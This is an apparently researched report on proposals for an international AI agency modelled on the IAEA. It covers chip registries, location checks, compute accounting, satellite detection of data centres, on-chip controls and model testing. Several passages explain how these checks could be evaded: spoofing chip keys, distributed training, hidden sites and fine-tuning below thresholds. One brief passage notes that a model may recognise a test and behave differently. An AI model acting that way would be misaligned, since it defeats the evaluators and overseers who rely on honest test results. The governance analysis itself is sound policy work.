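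The American delegation in New Delhi had other priorities. Its leader, Michael Kratsios, recalled Vice President Vance's effort a year earlier to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) concludes that Washington may support voluntary cooperation but opposes formal global structures for governing AI.

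In September 2026 Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga had nominated to succeed Guterres, went further than either man, at least in tone. She told the news agency AFP that governments should regulate AI the same way as nuclear weapons. Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), a Lithuanian version of the AFP story, reports that she wanted Presidents Trump and Xi to cooperate on AI instead of competing. She did not describe an agency, inspections or penalties. Her comparison is also ambiguous, because the NPT has one set of rules for the five recognised nuclear powers and another for everyone else.

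Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has also sought to become UN secretary-general. According to Envoy's *AI Will Test the Next UN Secretary-General*, he has called AI "in and by itself neutral" and offered relatively little on how to govern it, though he might seem the obvious person to design an AI equivalent of his agency.

Guterres made his last major appeal on 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados. He asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI's risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). He said they could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that governments needed common methods to evaluate and verify the risks, and that companies had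 to be accountable too (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). His proposal now had a deadline and a list of tasks, but it was for a framework rather than the agency he had once spoken of. He was due to leave office at the end of December, and governments had not yet chosen his successor.

### Seven jobs for an international body

People have proposed other institutions besides an inspectorate. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews the literature and sorts the proposals into seven models by function. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlines four institutions that would carry out most of the same functions.

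- **Scientific consensus.** Experts assess the evidence for governments, as the UN panel now does and as Ho and colleagues' Commission on Frontier AI would have done.
- **Political consensus.** Governments meet to agree on principles, as they do at the AI summits.
- **Coordination of regulation.** A body writes common standards and helps countries put them into practice.
- **Enforcement.** A body checks whether countries or companies obey the rules and responds if they don't.
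- **Emergency response.** A body prepares for crises and coordinates governments when one occurs.
- **Joint research.** Countries pool scientists and equipment, as they do at the physics laboratory CERN. Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project would give leading researchers compute and access to advanced models.
- **Shared benefits.** A body helps poorer countries to use the technology. Ho and colleagues' Frontier AI Collaborative would do this, much as the partnership Gavi does with vaccines.

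The IAEA combines enforcement with shared benefits and also writes standards. Altman's remarks in New Delhi better fit a body that responds to emergencies. So two people can both call for an IAEA for AI but want different organisations.

Ho and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, came closest to the IAEA with their proposed Advanced AI Governance Organization. It would set international standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance. They were cautious about monitoring because standards might not keep up with the technology, countries might see no reason to join, and adequate checks across major geopolitical divides would be "highly difficult". They saw more hope if the great powers came to regard safety as a shared interest.

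A body that distributes AI to share its benefits may also spread its dangers, because a capable general-purpose model can help a weapons programme as well as a hospital. Atoms for Peace had the same weakness, as India's first nuclear test showed.

### Belfield's agency and its chips agreement

Belfield, whose scheme for national licensing would make companies seek approval for large training runs, also designed an International AI Agency to check such rules across borders. It would have the IAEA's three tasks: setting standards, monitoring compliance and promoting access to the technology. He would build the agency from existing institutions, in five phases:

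1. National AI safety institutes test the leading models and learn how dangerous they are.
2. The institutes share data and methods. If they all agree on the steps for testing a model's biological skills, and their governments require those steps, the result is in effect an international standard.
3. Governments use the AI summits to agree on levels of risk and on what developers must do at each level. A permanent secretariat keeps the work going between summits.
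4. The new agency starts to monitor compliance. At first it only compares what companies have published with what they promised and with the findings of independent auditors. Later it could check the use of chips remotely.
5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres. They might examine randomly chosen chips to see whether anybody has tampered with the monitoring equipment.

He points out that the IAEA started small too. Its first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, applied only to research reactors and small power reactors. Governments didn't agree on standard terms for inspections until the agency was more than a decade old.

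By December 2026 the plan had reached only its second phase. Governments test models and compare methods, but they have never agreed on the danger levels that the third phase requires. Belfield's comparison with the IAEA's slow growth is also less reassuring than it sounds. Reactors changed little between 1957 and 1970, but frontier models changed so much between 2023 and 2026 that an agency that took 13 years to mature might spend most of that time regulating obsolete systems.

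The agency would have little power by itself, so Belfield also proposes a treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, which he calls an NPT for AI. The NPT bars members from exporting nuclear material or certain equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states unless IAEA safeguards apply. Under the chips agreement, members would likewise refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. A country that later came into compliance could buy again.

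To enforce this, the members would give each advanced chip an identity number and record every sale in a registry. Belfield thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin. Auditors would make random checks, and the last registered owner would be responsible for any missing chips. The most advanced AI chips make up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so the rules would not affect people who buy phones or laptops.

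Chips are a good lever because they go out of date within a few years, so a government can't hoard enough of them to ignore the agreement for long. Very few companies can make them, too. Belfield notes that each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making an AI chip depend on between one and three. The most important chip-making companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If those five governments agreed, they could impose the rules on almost everyone else.

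But the agreement would probably begin without China. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, because of hostility between America and China, Chinese anger over existing export controls and Western fears of espionage. He admits that the plan could antagonise China further, encourage smuggling and divide the world into countries that are allowed advanced AI and countries that are not. He argues that American export controls already do most of this damage and offer China no way to regain access, whereas the agreement would restore sales in return for verified safeguards.

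That answer was stronger in 2024, when he wrote it. Trump has since agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China without asking for any safeguards in return. The Chinese government has less reason to accept inspectors in exchange for powerful chips if it can already buy them.

### Trager's certified countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would decide whether a country's own system of standards, licences and liability met an international minimum. The country's regulator would deal with the companies, and the organization itself would never certify a company or a model.

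Aviation already has something like this. In May 2021 the FAA decided that Mexico's aviation regulator did not meet ICAO's standards. Until the FAA restored the country's rating in September 2023, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, however safe an individual airline was. Trager and colleagues also draw on the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering. The task force publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere then treat business from those countries with more suspicion.

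*International Governance of Civilian AI* proposes using trade restrictions to press countries to get certified. Countries could ban imports of goods from an uncertified country if AI was used anywhere in the supply chain, and could refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to it. The organisation could make both bans a condition of certification, so a country would have to restrict trade with uncertified countries to keep its own certificate.

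The scheme in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, starts from the fact that countries are already writing their own AI rules, over concerns that range from bias to existential risk. Certification would let those rules differ in detail as long as each country met the minimum standard. Governments would also not have to admit foreign inspectors to their most valuable data centres.

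The scheme covers only civilian AI, which means everything except systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. Trager and colleagues excluded these systems because civilian developers seemed to be ahead and arms control is slow. The exclusion makes the scheme easier to negotiate, but a government that wanted to avoid the rules could put its most dangerous project under the defence ministry.

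| | IAEA and NPT | Belfield's agency and chips agreement | Trager and colleagues' certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Nearly every country | Probably American allies first, without China | Countries that meet the minimum standard gain certification |
| Threshold | Amounts of nuclear material, such as 8 kg of plutonium | Large training runs, starting at about 10²⁶ FLOP | Minimum standards that countries would still have to agree |
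| Inspection | Nuclear plants and material | Companies and data centres, at first remotely | National regulation; companies answer to their own regulator |
| Benefits | Civilian nuclear technology | Advanced chips, research and access to AI | Trade with certified countries |
| Penalty | A report to the Security Council | No large purchases of advanced chips | Import bans, and possibly a ban on chip exports |

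Belfield thinks the difference between inspecting projects and certifying countries is a matter of degree, and a government could combine the two. The choice still affects what the international body would notice. Suppose a company in the United Arab Emirates, a large buyer of AI chips, secretly trained a dangerous model. Belfield's inspectors might find that a data centre's records didn't match its use of chips. Trager's organisation might learn only that the country had good laws and a regulator with enough staff. But Belfield's agency would need access to every large data centre, while Trager's would mostly need lawyers, auditors and some technical experts.

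Both schemes have stronger penalties than the IAEA because countries can impose them without the Security Council's approval. Even after a veto, Japan could refuse to export chipmaking equipment, or Brazil could refuse to import cars.

The United States is the hardest case for both schemes. It has no federal AI law that would let an official block a dangerous model, so it might well fail Trager's test immediately. AI now contributes to so many products that an import ban could apply to most American exports, and few governments would start a trade war of that size over a licensing rule. Belfield's agreement depends even more on American participation, since Nvidia designs most of the chips. Taiwan could in theory refuse to manufacture them for American data centres, but it relies on the United States for its defence. Either scheme would work best against middle-sized countries that might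 otherwise attract developers with lax rules, while the countries that build nearly all the frontier models would mainly supervise themselves.

### Lessons from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, and found that many of the lessons don't require the two technologies to be alike. Many critics reject the nuclear comparison because AI and uranium are so different, but that objection doesn't apply to these lessons.

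Hatz cites a 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude from the failure of the Baruch Plan that a rival won't see an agreement as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. This is a serious concern for Belfield's chips agreement, because its founders would be the United States and the allies that control the supply of chips. Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT succeeded where the Baruch Plan failed because the superpowers were by then vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

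Nuclear history also shows that a crisis can make governments consider ideas they would normally dismiss. Between 1944 and 1951, according to work by Zaidi and Dafoe that Hatz discusses, influential people seriously debated handing dangerous nuclear activities to an international authority, though the plan failed. If an AI disaster created a similar opportunity, governments would have little time to design an agency, which is a decent reason to work out the details now.

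Ding studied American nuclear cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and found that sharing complex safety measures required a lot of trust because each side risked revealing secrets. An AI agency would have to persuade companies and governments to take a similar risk.

Hatz's review probably makes the comparison look somewhat more useful than it is, because it covers only works that set out to learn from nuclear history and examine a nuclear case in some depth. But it does show that listing differences between AI and uranium isn't enough to refute a proposal. A difference matters when the proposal relies on the two being alike in that respect.

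### Four objections to the comparison

**States don't agree on how serious the danger is.** Critics argue that governments in 1957 knew what a nuclear bomb could do, while governments today disagree about whether frontier AI could cause a catastrophe. Belfield replies that the main powers already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that tests will show how serious the threat is. Since he wrote, the tests have improved and the UN panel has given every country the same account of the evidence. But states have agreed more easily that a danger exists than on how large it is, and inspectors need to know how large it is. The IAEA can tell a plant operator that 8 kilograms of plutonium is too much to lose, but no two major powers have agreed on an equivalent for a model's ability to hack or deceive.

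**Software is intangible.** Guterres acknowledged in 2023 that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world and leave very little trace. Belfield replies that training a frontier model takes large amounts of hardware and electricity. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, and he thinks another 10,000-fold increase is possible by 2030. A training run of that size would need tens of millions of chips and about 5 gigawatts of electricity, which he estimates is as much as a city of a million people uses.

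This reply is convincing about training but weak on everything that happens afterwards. IAEA inspectors look for missing material, but someone who steals a model can copy it, so nothing goes missing. The reply will also weaken as training gets cheaper. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million in four years, and many more organisations could afford to train one in an unmonitored data centre. An agency could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability, perhaps by several years, but probably couldn't prevent it permanently.

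Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the Russian news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because verification is "practically impossible". He cited the secrecy around advanced projects, the huge number of users and the many systems that contain AI. His argument is strongest against a comprehensive ban, the example he chose. An agency that monitored only the largest training runs could ignore almost all of those users.

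**Private companies lead AI development.** Governments ran most of the important nuclear programmes when they founded the IAEA, and Guterres thinks the private sector's role in AI has few parallels in other strategic technologies. OpenAI or Google could not join a treaty between countries, but countries routinely apply treaties to companies through national law. For example, the OPCW inspects private chemical plants, and the IAEA inspects privately owned nuclear plants. Belfield adds that an AI agency could focus on the 5 to 10 largest developers.

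Commercial secrecy is a more practical difficulty. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect its trade secrets. That treaty still has no inspectors. AI companies have more money for lobbying than the drug companies had, and a stolen model is worth more than what an inspector might learn from seeing a laboratory. Belfield would limit what inspectors can see, for example to whether somebody has tampered with a chip. Trager's scheme avoids most of the problem by keeping international officials out of the companies, but it depends on trust in each country's regulator.

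**AI has no clear line between civilian and military use.** Advanced chips designed for civilian use are already moving to the battlefield, according to Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). The same model can find flaws in a hospital's software for engineers to repair or for an army to exploit. Nuclear inspectors at least get a clue from uranium's enrichment level, because power stations rarely need the 60 per cent that Iran reached.

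The line between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology was never very clear either, as the Acheson-Lilienthal report recognised in 1946. An AI agency could avoid relying on that distinction by regulating the size of a training run or the dangerous abilities of a model, whatever its owner planned to do with it. Belfield's design largely does this. But the rules would then have to apply to armies and intelligence services, and the five recognised nuclear powers have never accepted compulsory inspection of their weapons programmes.

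### Iran and the last mile

In June 2025, while Israel was bombing Iran, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage considered what the war meant for the idea in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*. He writes that an IAEA for AI needs access to the largest data centres and a reputation for neutrality. The real IAEA largely had comparable access and a reputation for neutrality, and hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions about Iran, yet, he writes, "bombs are still falling". He concludes that such an agency may be necessary but would not be sufficient.

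Belfield had already answered the charge that the IAEA is a failure, saying that most assessments find it remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations. Both men can be right, because knowing the facts doesn't resolve a conflict of interest. Brundage thinks the 2015 deal with Iran might have prevented the war if it had survived, but the IAEA had no power to keep the United States in it.

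He still favours an AI agency. Hardly anybody wants AI to escape human control or help terrorists make a biological weapon, so governments could negotiate minimum standards and audit everyone with a lot of compute. Each developer would then know that its rivals were taking at least the basic precautions. But the standards might cover only the worst risks, because every major power would have to accept them.

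Inspectors could also have much less time to respond. Negotiators designed the 2015 deal so that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, which would leave time for diplomacy. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system might take hours, minutes or even seconds and others might take months, though he says nobody knows yet. The IAEA tries to detect a loss of plutonium within a month. An AI inspectorate with the same target could detect the fastest changes weeks too late, however thorough its inspections were. Brundage hopes that AI auditors could eventually help human inspectors keep up, but governments would have to trust the auditors too.

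He calls the remaining difficulty the "last mile". Inspectors could measure Iran's uranium, but they couldn't tell whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb, and even the American and Israeli governments seemed to disagree about that. With AI, he expects inspectors to be able to track the 10 largest data centres and the 10 most capable models, since each costs billions of dollars. The top 100 would be much harder, and the top 1,000 harder still. Even in the largest data centre, a company might switch off a safety feature that was slowing down its automated research, and inspectors wouldn't detect the change by counting chips.

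## Could inspectors check what AI developers are doing?

Most plans for inspecting AI start with chips. Of everything a developer needs, chips are the most like uranium because they are scarce, expensive and very hard to make in secret. Inspectors could count the chips in a large data centre today, but they could not yet confirm what the chips had computed without seeing secrets that companies and governments want to keep. They might also never find a small, undeclared data centre.

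### Why inspectors would start with chips

Developers need algorithms, data and skilled staff as well as compute, but compute is easier to control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons: inspectors can detect it by the electricity it uses, governments can deny it to others through export controls, and engineers can measure it in FLOP.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) names the few companies that AI chip production depends on. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. Inspectors could therefore count nearly every new AI chip by watching a handful of factories, and governments could halt production there as a last resort.

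### How many chips a training run needs

The size of the data centre follows from a simple division:

Chips needed = total FLOP ÷ (useful FLOP per second per chip × seconds of training)

Researchers often use Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, as the standard chip. Nvidia rates it at just under 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format most common in training. No developer gets that much in practice, because chips spend time waiting for data. Meta achieved 38 to 43 per cent of the rated speed when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on H100s, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second is a realistic figure.

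California's rules begin at training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. One chip contributes about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, so a developer would need roughly 32,000 chips to complete a run of that size in that time. At about $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $1 billion, and they would draw about 32 megawatts of electricity.

The lowest threshold that Koopmanschap and Barten found in eight proposals for international rules comes from a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor any group of chips at least as powerful as 16 H100s. The monitoring threshold is that low because 16 H100s, which fit in two servers, would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone with a smaller group would need even longer to break the ban, and by then the model would be badly out of date.

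However, 20 groups of 16 chips could finish the same run in three months if their owner linked them over the internet. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents. Nobody knows whether this method can keep pace with the most advanced models, but it gives inspectors more reason to check small data centres.

Progress in algorithms and chips also weakens any fixed threshold. The table shows what a developer would need to match the capability of the model in the 10²⁶ FLOP example if algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as Negele and colleagues estimated, and chips double in speed every two years.

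| | FLOP for the same ability | H100s for 90 days | Newest chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| In two years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 1,800 |
| In four years | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 400 | 100 |

If the legal limit stayed at 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer in four years could stay just below it and train a model that would take about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train today. If governments lowered the limit to keep up, inspectors would have to watch hundreds or thousands of much smaller sites.

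### Tracking chips after they leave the factory

A registry like the one in Belfield's chips agreement shows who is supposed to have each chip. Ansari thinks such a registry needs some engineering but no new science, and customs data already help investigators spot suspicious shipments.

A registry entry doesn't prove that a chip is where its owner says it is. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes how American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. At $30,000 each, that is around 5,000 chips, enough to complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about two months if they all ended up in one place.

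Location checks could catch some of this smuggling. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, allowing for the round trip. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's position.

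The weak point of location checks is the secret key that a chip uses to identify itself. If somebody extracts the key, another device can answer in the chip's place, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). A chip that stops answering may just be broken or switched off. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's CSET, concludes that location checks would be affordable and would give investigators useful leads, especially if combined with follow-up visits. But it also finds significant shortcomings that it says have had too little attention.

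Some of these checks are now starting. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia announced that certain cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products for audits by the US Commerce Department.

The Chip Security Act, a proposed US law, would require location checks. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster has nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions.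 Nvidia's December announcement makes Foster's account easier to believe.

In November, lawmakers were negotiating over whether to include the bill in the annual defence package. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

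The Chip Security Act may not lead to many surprise visits. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who is not a lawyer, examined the version that a House committee passed in March. On-site audits are only one of several methods the Commerce Department could choose, and the bill describes them as "periodic". Operators who know when inspectors are coming can prepare for them, which is why nuclear inspectors rely on short notice.

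### Finding data centres that nobody declared

The research group Epoch AI counts about 20.2 million frontier AI chips in existence. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Investigators could probably trace many of these, but Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million might still be missing. That would be 30 times as many as the 10²⁶ FLOP training run needs, although they are unlikely to all be in one place.

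It is easier to identify who owns AI chips than to find the data centres that hold them. Epoch has located data centres holding only 15 per cent of the chips, though it looked only for large ones and used public sources.

Inspectors can recognise a big data centre in satellite images by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs chillers or cooling towers that look too large for the building. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like that of a hotel or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit inside a 12-metre container that looks ordinary from the outside. One program for analysing satellite images detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones.

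Electricity records are of limited help to inspectors, because a steady load of 10 megawatts could come from a data centre, a chemical plant, a university campus or a cryptocurrency mine.

Four missed buildings are a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than academics. But none of the owners in the test were trying to hide their buildings. If owners did try, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, a range that includes the 32,000 in the example. They expect finding hidden data centres to be the first of an inspectorate's tasks to become impossible as dangerous models come to need less compute.

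*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that inspectors who watch only known chips cannot rule out research on better algorithms elsewhere. A breakthrough at a small secret site could further reduce the number of chips needed for every later violation.

### Inside the data centre

Much of the routine for inspecting a declared data centre would resemble a nuclear inspection. Inspectors would compare the chips' serial numbers with the operator's list and install cameras to record any removal of chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes on-site inspection as established but invasive. It lists a new method, timing a chip's replies, as non-invasive. No international body has the right to carry out on-site inspections for AI. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) therefore separates methods that need a suspected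 country's permission from those, such as satellites, that need little or none.

Scher and Thiergart assume that the United States and China might one day want to check on each other. They argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. If there is no secure way yet to verify the location of chips remotely, inspectors can go and count them. Inspectors can also check the cables, because training across many chips requires moving huge amounts of data between them, while answering a user's question mostly requires sending text. They could allow fast connections within a group of 128 chips and only slow ones to the outside. The group could then serve customers but would be of little use in a large training run.

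This arrangement would need only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. But it depends on training methods continuing to need fast connections. Ansari cites research in which developers spread large-scale training across chips connected with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

The general argument is persuasive for a government that wants to act quickly. But the approach replaces an engineering problem with a political one, because a country that distrusts its rival has to let the rival's inspectors into its most valuable buildings. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that this requires substantial political will.

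### Records of what the chips did

Once inspectors know how many chips a data centre has, they can ask its operator to account for each chip's time. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting, and it works much like the IAEA's accounting for plutonium. The operator declares every job, inspectors check a sample, and both sides work out how much chip time remains unexplained.

A small gap in a data centre's records could hide a large training run. A data centre with 40,000 H100s provides about 350 million chip-hours a year. If the operator can account for only 95 per cent of that time, the missing 17.5 million chip-hours are enough for 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is more than the EU's threshold for systemic risk and slightly more than OpenAI needed to train GPT-4. Chips break down and sit idle for innocent reasons, so inspectors would have trouble distinguishing ordinary waste from a secret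 project.

Cloud companies already keep records of computer use for billing, but proving that the records are true is harder. One method is to make the operator save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors then repeat a randomly chosen part of the training and check whether they get the same result. They would need a separate group of computers that both sides trusted not to leak the model, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

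Software can also infer what chips are doing from their use of electricity, memory and the network. In one set of tests that Ansari describes, it identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work, though these are the operators that inspectors enforcing a treaty would most need to catch.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest attaching external devices to the chips. Some would copy the data that passes between chips, and others would measure physical signs of activity such as power use. Engineers could fit some versions to chips already in use. Both governments would have to examine the devices first, since one that can read a rival's data traffic would also be very useful for spying.

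### Chips that report on themselves

A chip that kept its own tamper-proof record would save inspectors much of this work. Ansari, a computer engineer at the University of Chester, reviewed 20 hardware-related measures and rated how close each is to practical use. Some measures have both an easy version and a hard one, so they appear at more than one level. The table gives examples.

| Readiness | Examples |
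|---|---|
| Available now | Cloud billing records, electricity monitoring, on-site inspection, export controls |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, location checks by software, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research and development | Secure FLOP counters inside chips, proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches |
| Speculative | Chips that begin a large training run only after several parties approve it |

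Ansari's main finding is that the measures an international treaty needs most are among the least mature. Nvidia's H100 chip, for example, already has counters that record its operations. But Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, and an owner who controls the chip's basic software could interfere with them.

A more secure design would spread 10,000 control blocks across the chip. Each would have about 40,000 transistors and would disable part of the chip unless it regularly received a valid licence. Together, the blocks would use only about 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion transistors, but engineers would have to protect every block against physical attack, and Ansari suspects that 40,000 transistors are too few for that.

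Time is a bigger obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure controls of this kind, and another 4 years to get them into enough data centres. If they started now, the controls would be in wide use between about 2032 and the end of 2034, but Christiano fears a takeover within three years. By the time the chips arrive, China may also depend less on foreign suppliers, which would make it harder to insist on the controls.

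Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about one design, in which a separate secure processor monitors an AI chip from inside a sealed enclosure. They think engineers could design and test a version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. Ansari notes that the designers expect early versions to compromise on security, so each timetable may be right for a different level of protection.

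The controls don't have to be unbreakable. A government with a good laboratory could probably defeat the protection on one chip, but doing it to thousands would be extremely expensive. Ansari therefore recommends that tampering should leave evidence, the standard nuclear inspectors apply to their seals. A fault secretly built into every chip at the factory would be more dangerous, because it would affect all of them at once.

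Many countries would also object to controls that can switch off a chip, because they would not want hospitals or banks to depend on chips that a foreign government could disable. The IAEA, by comparison, can report a country but cannot turn off its reactors. Engineers have proposed requiring several governments to agree before anyone uses an off-switch, but nobody has worked out the details.

### Testing the models

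Chip records show how much computing a developer did, while tests give some idea of what the resulting model can do. Government institutes already run these tests, usually on models that developers supply.

To verify compliance with a treaty, inspectors would have to know that the model they tested was the one the developer used. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a protected part of a chip that would run only code both sides had approved and would hide the model's weights from the testers. Nvidia's chips offer a form of this protection. Ansari considers it suitable for small checks but not yet for proving what happened in a frontier training run, which involves thousands of chips at once.

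Even a perfectly secure test can give the wrong answer. If a model designs a working cyberattack, inspectors know that it has the ability. If the model fails, they may have asked the wrong question, or the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that full access to a model's weights and training records doesn't solve this problem. Nuclear inspectors don't face the risk that plutonium will behave differently during a test.

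AI also has no threshold equivalent to the IAEA's 8 kilograms of plutonium. FLOP is at best a rough substitute, because a developer can improve an existing model with further training that, according to Ansari, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the original run. A developer can also use a large model to teach a smaller one, which may then have similar abilities but stay under the threshold.

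### Asking the staff

A company's employees may know things that no instrument can detect, such as whether an executive ordered them to switch off a safety feature. Baker and colleagues count interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence among six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. The other three rely on features inside chips, copies of the data that passes between chips, and physical sensors.

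Methods that rely on people reporting what they know need the least preparation. California already protects AI employees who report serious dangers, and an exile group rather than inspectors revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. No international programme exists for AI employees to report such dangers. One would need a safe way for them to contact inspectors abroad, and perhaps somewhere for them to live afterwards.

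Nobody knows how well whistleblowing would work. Baker and colleagues think it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A project with thousands of staff would be hard to hide, but a government could give the secret part to a small, carefully chosen team. As AI does more of the programming, a secret project may also need fewer people, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers. Interviews can also fail because some people lie well.

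Baker and colleagues believe each of the six methods could eventually provide useful evidence on its own. But they expect that a determined government could get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) judges that workable approaches are available and argues that research now would make a later agreement cheaper and less risky to accept. Harack is more doubtful about detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, and expects such rules to face severe political obstacles.

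### Which nuclear tools would work for AI?

Christina Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) assessed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries. For each one, Krawec looked for an equivalent for AI models or compute and considered the technology, institutions, politics and time it would require. Many of the tools measure nuclear material, but several don't depend on radioactivity. The paper discusses three in detail, with very different results.

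The most promising option is a database of public information. The IAEA has software that collects news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the results for the countries they cover. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without permission from any government or company. Epoch AI's lists of chips and data centres already provide some of the information. Such a database would miss anything that left no public trace, but inspectors could use it to check whether a country's declarations were plausible.

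Krawec rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible. Countries can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, for example about their uranium trade. AI companies likewise publish system cards, and they could add figures on compute or more detailed safety test results, though they can leave out anything embarrassing.

Krawec rates a compulsory inventory lowest of the three tools because no international authority exists that could demand one and keep it confidential. A nuclear plant has to list all its nuclear material, and a data centre could list all its chips, memory and networking equipment just as easily. The inventory is the most important of the three tools because safeguards depend on such declarations, but researchers cannot create it by themselves.

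### Secrets

An inspector who copied the weights of a frontier model would have the whole product. Data centres may also hold military plans, medical records and the private messages of millions of people.

Belfield proposes limiting what inspectors can see. They could count chips without seeing any code, or run an approved test that returns only a pass or a fail. But they would then have less evidence if the result looked suspicious. Baker and colleagues also warn that a system for monitoring the world's compute could concentrate power in whoever controls it. They would monitor only operations that use thousands of chips for months, which would protect universities and small companies but leave smaller violations unexamined.

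### Running a model can be as dangerous as training it

Most thresholds apply to training, but a model can also do harm when very many copies of it run at once. Running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token it writes, or 10¹² FLOP per token for a model with 500 billion parameters. If the 32,000 chips from the example worked as efficiently as they do in training, they could produce about 13 million tokens a second, enough for roughly 250,000 copies each writing 50 tokens a second. Real systems are less efficient, but even at a tenth of that rate the data centre could run 25,000 AI agents at once.

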